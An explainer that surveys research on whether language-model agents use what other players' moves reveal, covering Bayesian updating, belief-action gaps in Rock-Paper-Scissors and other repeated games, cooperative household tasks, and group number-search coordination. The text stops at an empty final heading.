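# How language model agents use or ignore what other participants' moves reveal

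## What a move reveals, and what it means to ignore it

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of a situation and chooses an action. Developers often put several agents in a shared setting, such as a card game, an auction or a software project, where each agent can see at least some of what the others do. An agent can use those moves as evidence, for example by inferring something about a player's hidden hand from a bet, or by not repeating an attempt it saw fail. Researchers have begun to test how well agents do this, and a small invented game can show what they are testing.

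Six cards are numbered 1 to 6. A referee lays one card face down, and its number is the code. Agents A, B and C each get one of the other cards, which only the holder can see, and the last two cards go into a box. The agents take turns guessing the code aloud. A guesses 4, and the referee tells the whole table that 4 is wrong. B, who holds card 2, goes next and also guesses 4.

B's guess had no chance of being right, while 1, 3, 5 or 6 would each have had one chance in four. Real agents do make this sort of mistake. *Skill-Pro* (2026), a paper on agents that learn reusable skills, prints the log of a Mastermind game in which the model guessed 1 2 3 4, learned that no digit was in the right place, and submitted 1 2 3 4 again on its next turn. Three guesses later it tried the same code once more. (There the model was repeating its own guess, not another player's.)

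The rules, A's guess and the referee's answer are public information, which every participant can observe. The card in an agent's hand is private information, which only one participant observes. The code is hidden from everyone. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, divide the information in card and word games in the same way.

Because the referee spoke to the whole table, the failure of 4 is also common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the referee had whispered the same news to each agent separately, all three would know that 4 was wrong, but A could not count on B knowing it. (The formal logic of public announcements, which comes up with the muddy children puzzle, is about this difference.)

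Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe or intend, and to predict what they will do. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report of a competition with 944 submitted agents, also includes acting on those conclusions in its definition. An agent can be good at drawing such conclusions but still act on them badly.

### What B should conclude

The referee says that the code is not 4. B can also infer from A's guess of 4 that A does not hold card 4, because an agent holding that card would know that 4 could not be the code and would not have guessed it.

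Bayes' rule says how far such evidence should move a belief. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*,

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*).

The left side is the posterior, the probability a reasoner should give to *h* after seeing *e*. Suppose B wants to know whether C holds card 4. Before anyone speaks, card 4 is equally likely to be in any of five places: face down as the code, in A's hand, in C's hand, or in either of two places in the box. So P(*h*) is 1/5. Assume A guesses at random among the five numbers it does not hold. Then A says "4" with probability 1/5 if the card is anywhere except A's hand, and zero if A has it, so P(*e*) is 4/5 × 1/5 = 4/25. The posterior is (1/5 × 1/5) / (4/25) = 1/4. The referee's answer then rules out the face-down place, which also had probability 1/4, and the chance that C holds the card rises to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

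An agent that used only what the referee said would arrive at a probability of 1/4. Getting from there to 1/3 requires reasoning about why A made that guess, and the result is only as reliable as the agent's assumption about A. If A opens every game with 4 whatever it holds, the guess is equally likely under every hypothesis, and the agent should stay at 1/4.

Sobotka and colleagues use a log-odds version of the rule. When an opponent makes move *a*, the log-odds between two hypotheses *z* and *z′* about that opponent should change by log[π<sub>z</sub>(*a*) / π<sub>z′</sub>(*a*)], where π<sub>z</sub>(*a*) is the probability of the move if *z* is true. If the move is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the log-odds don't change.

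### Measuring whether an agent ignored a move

An agent ignores a move when the resulting change in the public record should alter its belief or action but doesn't. One way to test this is to run B's turn twice, changing only the rejected number, and see whether B's guess or stated probabilities differ.

The idea is older than language model agents. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied small neural networks that learned to send each other messages while playing simple games. They called it "positive listening" when a message changed the receiver's behaviour, and they found agents whose messages predicted their own next action but had no effect on anyone else. They also showed that averaging over rounds can hide listening. Suppose one player always announces its move truthfully and the other always picks the best reply, but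 the payoffs change at random each round. On average, the replies look unrelated to the announcements, even though the second player uses every one of them. A test for listening therefore has to vary the message while holding the rest of the situation fixed.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their "state-blind share" is the proportion of decisions at which an agent takes the same action in every situation it saw with the same legal moves. They ran three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters through five small games with hidden information. A near-optimal reference player varied its action with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. The model never varied its action in 10 of these, varied it at every decision in 8, and varied it at only some decisions in the other 20. These counts depend heavily on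 settings. Of the 46 combinations where the share could be measured, the model was completely state-blind in 16 when it always gave its most likely answer, but in only 5 when the researchers allowed a little randomness.

Repeating a failed guess does not prove that an agent ignored the failure. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely a model was to choose a failing move before and after the transcript recorded the attempt and the error message. Across eight very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters), the record made the failed move more likely by 1.38 nats per token, or roughly a factor of four for each fragment of text in the move. Almost all of the increase came from having the move's wording in the prompt. These models therefore reacted to the record, but in the wrong direction. The effect held for illegal moves but not for legal, losing ones, and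 one of the eight models did the opposite, so the result may not hold for large models. To tell whether a model ignored a failure, a test needs to measure how likely the move was both before and after the failure was recorded.

### Four causes that look alike from outside

If the test shows that the rejection made no difference to B, there are at least four possible reasons, and each needs a different fix.

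The rejection may never have been in the prompt. A language model retains nothing between calls on its own, so it can use A's guess only if the surrounding software includes that guess in its input. Kingston and colleagues compared agents that had no memory of earlier hands with agents that received a running summary, either alone or with a transcript. Memory made actions less uniform in 9 of the 13 model-game pairings where uniformity could fall. But the researchers did not test whether equally long filler text would have the same effect, and only 4 pairings still showed the fall when decoding was slightly random. For a single failure, reading the model's input is a much simpler check.

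The rejection may have been in the prompt, but the model failed to use it because the history was long. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking stock in several warehouses, and asked a question with a known answer at every turn. With the full transcript in the prompt, the models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. When a short, correct summary of the current state replaced the transcript, they answered between 65% and 71% of those later questions correctly. The summary also shortened the prompt and removed the model's earlier mistakes, so the experiment gives better evidence that a summary helps than of why it helps.

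Şenol's models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all much weaker than the current best. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models do worse when information arrives over several turns than when they get it all at once. It is less clear how much of this happens because models lose track of the state. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had 12 models play Chinese chess endgames, either with the board shown after every move or with only the list of moves. The average win rate was 4.15% with the board and 1.82% without it. But the second condition also had a different prompt and less feedback, and a follow-up separated these effects. On positions it had already won, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 48.3% of trials with board updates and query commands, 41.7% without either, and 20.0% under the full restricted condition.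 For that model, not seeing the board explains only a small part of the drop.

B may also see the rejection and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Sobotka and colleagues use the term "observation-belief gap" for the difference between what the record supports and what the agent believes. They had Llama 3.1 70B play repeated two-player games and read its beliefs about the opponent from its internal activity. The model updated these beliefs by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little in later ones. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a starker pattern against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. As the rounds went by, the games split into those where the model had identified the strategy and those where it had not.

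Finally, B may believe that 4 is impossible and guess it anyway. The most careful measurements of this belief-action gap come from poker.

### Why win rates cannot separate the causes

Many multi-agent benchmarks report who won or how many points a team scored. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test planning and social reasoning together, using planning puzzles, board games, the negotiation game Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on one another's hints. SPIN-Bench scores the game by the team's final points, out of 25. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the test, averaged 16.4 points with two players and 14.2 with five. The researchers take the decline as a sign that the model struggles to coordinate beliefs among more agents.

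That may be right, but the score would look the same under any of the four causes. The benchmark's software gives each model the current state, the legal actions and "relevant history", so a hint could be missing from the prompt. With five players, more moves come between a model's turns, and it could overlook a hint among them. The model could also misread the hint, or read it correctly and play the wrong card. DeepSeek R1 averaged 6.0 points with two players and 16.0 with three, which is hard to explain with any simple account of what extra partners do.

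SPIN-Bench evaluates single moves in its board games, and its results show that a model can often choose highly ranked moves and still lose. In Connect Four, a solver ranked 83.1% of o1's moves among the three best, yet o1 lost every game against that solver. The board has only seven columns, so a player choosing at random would pick a top-three move at least three times in seven. Chai and colleagues found something similar with much newer models, which won only 13.9% of the trials in which they opened with the engine's preferred first move.

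Wins can also come from other players' mistakes. In the *MINDGAMES* contest, the top-ranked small agent in the hidden-role game Secret Mafia made an invalid move in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made one in 129 of those games. The agent ranked highly partly because it stayed in the game while others broke the rules.

The alternative is to score each decision. Kingston and colleagues ask the model at every turn for its probabilities about the opponent's hidden state, in a separate call from the one that picks the action. They compare the stated belief with the Bayesian posterior, and then compare the action with the best reply to that belief. In the code game, if B said that 4 had no chance and guessed it anyway, B would have failed to act on its stated belief. If B still gave 4 a probability of 1/5, something would have gone wrong before B stated its belief, and one would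 check the prompt and the history next.

This method also has weaknesses. The model might act on a belief other than the one it states, and the two calls in this experiment described the opponent differently, which alone could produce a mismatch. The posterior also assumes that the opponent plays a near-optimal strategy, so an agent that correctly noticed that its opponent always bets would receive a lower score for it.

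### When ignoring a move is rational

Ignoring a move is sometimes correct. If A always opens with 4, B can learn nothing from the guess itself, though B can still learn from the referee's answer. In 8 of the 46 readable combinations in the study by Kingston and colleagues, the reference player's action never changed with the situation, so a model that also didn't react made no mistake there. Testing a model fairly therefore requires first working out what a good player would have done with the same record.

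There is some evidence that agents can tell signals from noise. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) describes games in which agents received numbers before choosing an action. When the numbers came from other agents, the receivers' decisions were statistically associated with them in roughly a third of the testable combinations of model, game and assigned personality. When the researchers substituted random numbers that looked the same, an association appeared about as often as expected by chance. Ignoring the random numbers was correct, but these results do not show that the receivers understood the other agents' messages.

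A long record can also be uninformative. A partner who has cooperated in every round so far might always cooperate, or might follow the "grim" strategy of cooperating until the other side defects once and then defecting forever. Until the agent defects, both kinds of partner would make the same moves, so the odds between them should stay where they started, however many rounds go by. Defecting would show the agent which kind it faces, but a grim partner would never cooperate again.

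## A partner who always makes the same move

A partner that never changes its move is the easiest to learn about. In *Position*, a paper arguing that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that picked one move at random and repeated it every round. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Every prompt contained the rules and the result of every earlier round. If the program has played Rock for a few rounds, it is sensible to play Paper for the rest of the game.

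The first models tested could predict that the partner would play Rock again, but they kept choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often.

### Predicting a move and answering it

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict correctly what another participant believes or will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act well given how that participant behaves. A person who notices that an opponent only plays Rock will both expect Rock and play Paper, so researchers testing people can measure the prediction and assume the action will follow. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for language models.

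In this game, the literal score is simply the share of the partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional score is regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what it could have earned against the same partner. Over *T* rounds,

Δ<sub>functional</sub> = Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> (r*<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t</sub>),

where r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward in round *t* of a player who responds to this partner in the best possible way, and r<sub>t</sub> is the agent's own reward. The best reply to constant Rock earns 1 point every round, so regret per round here is 1 minus the agent's average score.

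To compare prediction accuracy with lost points, the researchers also calculated how many points an imaginary player would lose by always playing the move that beats the model's predicted move. Suppose the partner plays Rock. If the model wrongly predicts Scissors, the imaginary player plays Rock and ties, which is 1 point worse than winning. If the model wrongly predicts Paper, the player plays Scissors and loses, which is 2 points worse than winning. When both errors are equally common, the player loses an average of 1.5 points per wrong prediction. Meta's Llama-2 70B Chat predicted 92.1% of moves correctly, so a player acting on its predictions would have lost 0.079 × 1.5, or about 0.119 points per round, whereas the model actually lost 0.857.

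Playing the best reply in all 100 rounds earns 100 points. The model would have earned about 88 by acting on its predictions, but it earned about 14.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Points lost per round by acting on the predictions | Points actually lost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Llama-2 13B | 96.7% | 0.049 | 1.015 |
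| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

The table-keeping program, included for comparison, predicts the partner's moves by counting past ones. It chooses its own moves by recording what each one earned and trying those it has little data on. It started without the rules and still did far better than any of the language models, all of which date from 2023. The difference between the last two columns is a belief-action gap measured in points.

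### Why even play is safe, and what it costs here

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, because then neither can gain by changing. This even mix wins, ties and loses equally often against any opponent, so it earns 0 on average. Any other mix loses on average to some opponent. For instance, a player who chooses Rock more often than Scissors loses to someone who always plays Paper.

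Against a partner who always plays Rock, the even mix still earns 0, while Paper would earn 1, so the mix has a regret of 1 point per round. Any agent that ignores its partner will average the same regret across the three possible partners, because each move beats one of them, ties with another and loses to the third. Llama-2 13B and Falcon 40B did no better than this, within the margin of error, and Llama-2 70B Chat did only slightly better.

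A player needs very little evidence to justify leaving the even mix. Suppose a player starts out thinking that every mixture of the partner's moves is equally likely. After the player sees *n* moves, all Rock, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 3) that the next move is Rock. After one Rock this is 1/2, with 1/4 each for Paper and Scissors, so playing Paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point on average. After ten Rocks it earns 10/13.

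An agent can play Paper against a partner who always plays Rock and still guard against a trap. If the partner switches to Scissors after 50 rounds, the agent can return to the even mix at once, having lost one round after winning dozens. The risk of a trap therefore does not justify failing to play Paper. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play is the right goal in a closed system where every participant is an AI, but they argue that real agents also have to deal with people and imperfect programs, and that playing for the worst case wastes a lot of value with such partners.

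### Better prompts and later models

The researchers tried several known prompting methods on Mixtral, asking it to reason in writing before moving (chain of thought), to carry plans or reflections from one round to the next, or to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. None of these brought its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors below the 0.542 of the plainest prompt. Even with a prediction that was right 92% of the time, Mixtral lost 0.643 points per round.

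Llama-3 70B, from 2024, did better. Its regret was 0.444 when the prompt only asked for a move, 0.213 with chain of thought, and 0.121 when the prompt also included three examples of good reasoning. The examples also helped in a game where the two players earn points only by choosing the same option, cutting regret from 1.391 to 0.526. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, the prompt with examples raised regret from 0.996 to 2.773.

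In a further test, the researchers removed the need for prediction by telling Llama-3 70B which move its partner was about to make, but the model still lost 0.238 points per round. Stressing in the prompt that the model should maximise its reward reduced the loss to 0.153. Removing the payoff rules from that prompt reduced it further, to 0.103, while removing the history instead raised it to 1.275, which is worse than choosing at random.

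The likely reason is that the moves in this version had arbitrary names, the letters J, F and B, so knowing that paper beats rock was no help. Without the history, the model had to find the winning reply in the rules, and it mostly failed to. With the history, it could repeat whatever had won before. This makes the original result look less like a problem with understanding others. An agent that knows the rules and the partner's next move, and still chooses badly, is failing to work out the best reply. (The first experiment labelled the moves R, P and S, so this may not be the whole explanation there.)

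The last model in the paper is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning its developers trained it on the larger model's written reasoning. It lost only 0.074 points per round, about the same as the table-keeping program. But it predicted only 63.7% of its partner's moves, and would have lost 0.544 points per round by acting on those predictions. An agent can play well here without predicting well, because it can keep repeating the move that won. That habit fails against a tit-for-tat partner, who copies the agent's last move, since repeating a move then produces a tie every time and a regret of 1. Against this partner, the distilled model's regret rose to 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the program.

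Its poor predictions may be part of a wider pattern. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models answered theory-of-mind questions less accurately as their written reasoning grew longer.

### A partner who takes turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found a similar gap in GPT-4. It played the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players each choose between two options and score nothing unless they match. Matching on the first option gives GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and matching on the second reverses the amounts. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so the researchers programmed a partner that alternated between the options, starting with the first.

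GPT-4 chose its favourite option in all ten rounds. It matched its partner half the time and earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by alternating too. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it read the same game as an outside observer.

Asking for a prediction before each choice helped much more here than it did with Mixtral. GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and it matched its partner in 80% of rounds instead of 50%. With a partner who always chose the option GPT-4 liked less, matches rose from 60% to 90%. The researchers then had 195 people play against either plain GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. Pairs with the predicting version coordinated more often, and the people in them scored higher. These results suggest that GPT-4 already had the information it needed but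 did not use it unless asked for a prediction. Riemer and colleagues found that the same method left most of the gap in place over 100 rounds, though they used different models.

In the same study's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, GPT-4 faced a partner that defected once and cooperated in every later round, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. This need not mean that GPT-4 failed to notice the partner had changed. Measured by regret, defecting was its best reply, because defecting against someone who will cooperate regardless earns 10 points per round, while cooperating earns 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 exactly what the partner would do, it defected in every round. The two players together earn less when GPT-4 defects (10 points instead of 16).

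### What stories can and cannot test

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models use short stories. In a classic one, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, Maxi goes out to play, and his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. To say where Maxi will look for it, a reader has to keep Maxi's belief separate from the chocolate's real location. According to van Duijn and colleagues, none of the children aged 3 to 4 in the original study pointed to the blue cupboard, while 86% of those aged 6 to 9 did.

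The story and its answer are widely available online, so a model may have memorised them. Researchers check for this by changing a detail that matters, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors, and such changes have sharply reduced models' scores. Newer tests cover a much wider range of situations. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 items of 46 types. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks about beliefs, but also asks the model to predict what the person in the story will do or to judge something the person has done. It reports a gap between inferring a mental state and applying it.

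Even when a story is new and the question is difficult, the model learns what to think about from the question, whereas nobody in a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors asks what the partner will do next. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they know about other minds only when the text looks like a theory-of-mind problem, which would explain why asking for a prediction helped GPT-4. The model also has nothing to win or lose in a story, and the characters don't react to its answer. Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside the models themselves, and the poker experiments are the best example.

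Games avoid these problems but bring in another, since a model might do badly only because it misunderstands the rules. The hidden-role game Avalon makes it easy to distinguish that from a failure to learn from other players' behaviour. In the version that *AVCORP* (2026) describes, three players are Good and two are Evil. The Evil players know everyone's side, and the Good players know only their own. A model can therefore work out from the rules alone whether an Evil player knows who the other one is. But the rules tell a Good player only that each of the other four has a 1/2 chance of being Evil, and any better estimate has to come from what they say and do. A fair test would ask about both the rules and which players are Evil, and score the two separately.

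### Seven newer models in a shared house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures literal and functional theory of mind on the same tasks, using more recent models. Its 300 tasks are set in simulated 3D homes, and nearly all are for two or three agents. Each agent knows private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs in, but cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. The functional score is based on whether the objects and furniture end up in the right state. At the end, each agent answers questions about what the others know, which determine the literal score.

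In one task, only agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, which was in a kitchen agent 0 could not enter. Agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and sent agent 2 to put the frame there. Agent 0 passed on the right number at turn 16, when the episode was nearly over.

The paper's main result comes from its hard split. None of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini-Pro and o3, completed any task in all three of its attempts, while they answered 45.0% of belief questions correctly on average. But these two numbers use different standards. The first requires three successes out of three, and the second is an average over single attempts. Averaging the seven models' results on each standard gives a fairer comparison:

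| Split and standard | Tasks completed | Belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split, average attempt | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Standard split, all three attempts | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Hard split, average attempt | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Hard split, all three attempts | 0% | 16.4% |

The gap on the hard split is still large. There is almost no gap on the standard split, where both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. Three models had some missing runs, which were counted as failures, but the four models with complete runs show the same pattern.

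The benchmark's design explains part of this. An AI agent wrote the tasks from examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed (80% for the standard split and 90% for the hard one). The pipeline then kept a task only if a model failed it under normal conditions and passed it when every agent could see all the private facts. This selected tasks that models failed to carry out, but the belief questions had no similar filter. Those questions seem to have been easier on the hard split, where the models' accuracy more than doubled. The results show that models can fail such tasks while correctly answering questions about them, but not how often this would happen in ordinary shared work. The samples are also small, since the reported percentages fit about 40 tasks per split rather than the full 150.

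Acting also requires more than understanding what teammates know. To complete a task, an agent has to find objects, plan a route and choose whom to message before time runs out, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. A belief question may only require predicting what a teammate would report about whether a cabinet is open, and an agent can sometimes guess correctly. Juneja and colleagues partly address these extra demands by requiring that agents succeed when they share all the private facts, which rules out tasks that are physically too difficult. But sharing everything also removes the need to plan who should tell what to whom, and an agent could be bad at that planning even if it understands what its teammates know.

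The questions also come after the episode has ended, when an agent may know things that it didn't know when it acted. A wrong action followed by a right answer therefore doesn't always mean that the agent failed to use a belief.

The researchers also read 40 failed attempts and blamed 37 on coordination problems, such as withheld facts, messages sent to the wrong teammate or requests that a teammate could not carry out. This is better evidence than the headline comparison that the agents failed because they had trouble dealing with each other. But in some of the examples, an agent did a job and never told a teammate, which by itself would not lower the functional score.

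In Rock, Paper, Scissors, imagining a player who trusts the model's predictions puts both scores in the same units. In a household version, researchers would ask each agent for its beliefs during the task, give those beliefs to a planning program, and count how many tasks the program completes.

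## Rejected guesses in a group number search

An agent whose partner always plays Rock has to find the right reply only once. The problem is harder when everyone adjusts at the same time. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced a game called Group Binary Search to study how people handle this, and researchers have since had language models play it.

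A computer picks a target between 51 and 100. Each player submits a number from 0 to 50 without talking to the others or seeing their numbers, and the computer adds the numbers up. If the total is wrong, every player gets the same feedback. Directional feedback is only "too high" or "too low", while numerical feedback includes the size of the error, such as "too low by 17". The players then submit new numbers, for up to 15 rounds. They all win or lose together, so nobody has a reason to bluff.

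### Why seeing the feedback is not enough

Suppose four players each submit 10 and the target is 60. The total is 40, and all four learn that it is 20 too low. Each player adds the missing 20, so the total jumps to 120, which is 60 too high. Each player then tries to subtract 60 but can go no lower than 0, so the total falls to 0. In the next round everyone goes up to 50, the most the rules allow, and the total is 200. The group can swing between 0 and 200 until the rounds run out.

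Every player here read the feedback correctly and moved in the right direction. But each one forgot that the other three had the same message and would respond to it too. If *n* players each correct a fraction *c* of an error *e*, the next error is

*e*′ = (1 − *nc*) × *e*.

If *n* players each correct a fraction *c* of the group's error, the error is multiplied by 1 − *nc*. When four players each correct the whole error, this factor is −3, so the error triples and changes sign. If each corrects a quarter of it, the error disappears at once. A group closes in on the target only if each player corrects less than 2/*n* of the error, which for 17 players is less than 12%.

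Equal shares don't always work either, because the numbers have to be whole. If the target is 62 and four players all submit 15, the total is 60, and if they all submit 16, it is 64. Players who always act alike can only reach totals divisible by the size of the group. To reach any other total, some players have to change their numbers while others keep theirs, and they can't discuss who will change. Roberts and Goldstone describe a strategy in which each player decides at random whether to change. If the total is off by 1 and each of four players changes their number by 1 with probability 1/4, exactly one of them changes about 42% of the time.

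### How people settle down

Roberts and Goldstone tested 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. The students rarely adjusted their numbers by an equal share of the group's error. In rounds where the error divided evenly among the players, about 15% of people in small groups made that adjustment, and nobody in the large groups did.

The students kept making changes of about the same size while the message stayed the same, and made smaller ones when it switched from "too low" to "too high" or back, which is a sign that the group has just overshot. Simulated players who followed this rule took 10.29 rounds on average in directional games, close to the students' 10.51, while those who made random changes in the right direction took 13.63. The simulated players had no beliefs about each other, so a group can do as well as the students did without any theory of mind.

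Many people in the large groups said afterwards that they had stopped changing their number near the target because they expected someone else to make the last correction. At least one person in every large group deliberately moved the wrong way to cancel out an expected overreaction. The groups would have finished sooner without these moves.

### Language models in the same groups

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, repeated the experiment with four language models, using the same group sizes and targets. The newest model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, dates from September 2025. The prompt named the other players, so each agent could count them. Each agent also kept a record of its own numbers and the feedback from every earlier round.

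The table shows the percentage of games solved within 15 rounds when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Small groups had 2 or 3 players, medium groups 4 to 7, and large groups 10 to 17.

| Players | Small, numerical | Small, directional | Medium, numerical | Medium, directional | Large, numerical | Large, directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97.7 | 86.4 | 64 | 48 | 50 | 35 |
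| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.7 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 30 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100 | 95.5 | 72 | 56 | 45 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.3 | 88.6 | 12 | 56 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.7 | 95.5 | 4 | 76 | 5 | 15 |

In small and medium groups, both DeepSeek models solved at least as many games as the students. In large groups, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus solved only one fewer of the 20 games than the students did with each kind of feedback. DeepSeek-V3 needed the step-by-step prompt to do this well. When it answered directly, it solved 70.5% of the small numerical games and 5% of the large ones.

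The human scores for directional games are uncertain. Maini and colleagues report that the students took an average of 9.29 rounds in small groups, but the 2011 paper gives 6.78 for the same sessions. DeepSeek-V3 took 6.72, so it was either much faster than the students or about as fast. The two papers give similar figures for numerical games, where the students in small groups were a little faster than either DeepSeek model (4.34 rounds, against 5.02 and 5.37).

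Llama and Gemini did worse when they knew the exact error. In medium groups, Llama solved 76% of games with directional feedback and 4% with numerical feedback. When it failed, its last total was off by about 4 on average in directional games and by 42 in numerical ones. This is likely because each agent tries to correct the whole error when it knows the exact figure, as in the four-player example.

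Maini and colleagues measured overshooting by fitting a line relating each error to the change in the group's total that followed. A slope of −1 means the group corrects by exactly the right amount. The students averaged −0.767, correcting too little, and the models averaged −1.386, correcting too much. This slope is −*nc* in the equation above, so a group with a steady slope of −1.386 would still cut its error by more than half every round. Errors stop shrinking as the slope approaches −2, where each is as large as the last. Gemini's slope in medium groups was −1.920 with step-by-step reasoning. The DeepSeek models were very close to −1 in small groups, closer than the students, but overshot more as the groups grew.

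Even the models that matched the students' scores played differently. As a human group approached the target, fewer of its members changed their numbers, especially in the larger groups. In numerical games, 4% of people in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups kept one number for the whole game. This makes the game easier for the rest, because if three people in a group of 17 keep their numbers, only 14 have to coordinate. No model kept one number for a whole game, and the agents went on changing theirs much more often than the students did. The students also got faster from game to game, while no model clearly improved.

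Advice did not fix this. The researchers told agents in small groups to find a consistent role and to react less if the others seemed to overreact, and showed them the group's actual total. The agents took longer in five of six comparisons. Mixing different models in a group, so that the agents would not all act alike, also didn't help when the feedback was numerical. The mixed groups solved 13.6% of the small games and none of the medium or large ones.

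Training had more effect. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason. During training, the model went from almost never keeping its number to almost always doing so. The groups that solved the most games often consisted of versions from the middle of training, which makes sense because a group can't correct its errors if nobody changes their number.

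### Telling agents to think about the others

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) made the game harder by giving groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents only directional feedback and not telling them how many others were playing. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first was plain. The second gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the persona and also asked the agent to consider what the others might guess and adjust its own number to complement theirs.

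All three prompts told the agents to start with binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. This is good advice for one player, but it pushes ten agents towards the same number. As Riedl points out, a group of identical binary searchers solves the game only when the target is divisible by the size of the group.

GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl then tried four other models, with 100 groups for each prompt:

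| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

All four models did better with personas, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Adding an instruction to think about the other agents lowered the success rate of three of the models.

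Riedl also measured coordination separately from success, partly by testing whether the agents took on different roles. Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from every guess, then tested whether a statistical model fitted better when it allowed each agent its own usual level or its own trend. With GPT-4.1, more groups showed such differences when the agents had personas, and more still when they were also told to think about the others.

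Another measure used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For every set of three agents, Riedl calculated how well their current guesses predicted the group's error on the next round. Guesses that drift over time can produce some mutual information, so Riedl removed each agent's trend and subtracted the typical result from shuffled rounds. The remaining mutual information was about zero with the plain and persona prompts, but clearly above zero when agents were told to think about the others. This instruction made the groups' behaviour more predictable but did not reliably make them more successful.

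The results on synergy are harder to interpret. Synergy is information you can get from several agents' guesses together but not from any one of them alone. (If you toss two coins, you can't tell whether they match by looking at only one.) Synergy between pairs of agents was significant in 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups, but in only 18% of the groups told to think about the others. A different test, based on the whole group's error, was significant in about 3.5% of groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although a test combining all the groups was highly significant. Riedl estimates that thinking about the others helped performance indirectly by increasing synergy early in the game, but this estimate falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

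These measures can't show whether an agent worked out what another agent would do. The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence. One GPT-4.1 agent chose 6 because it thought others might pick 4 or 5 and someone else 7 or 8. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck. They learned that the total was too low when they guessed 8 and too high when they guessed 9, and they kept rereading the instructions because there is no whole number in between. They had treated feedback about the group's total as feedback about their own guess, and missed that the others had probably changed their numbers too. Riedl made Qwen3 more reliable by telling it to repeat its last guess if it caught itself re-evaluating more than once. That instruction also makes agents repeat their guesses more often, which may itself have helped the groups.

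### How often agents repeat a rejected answer

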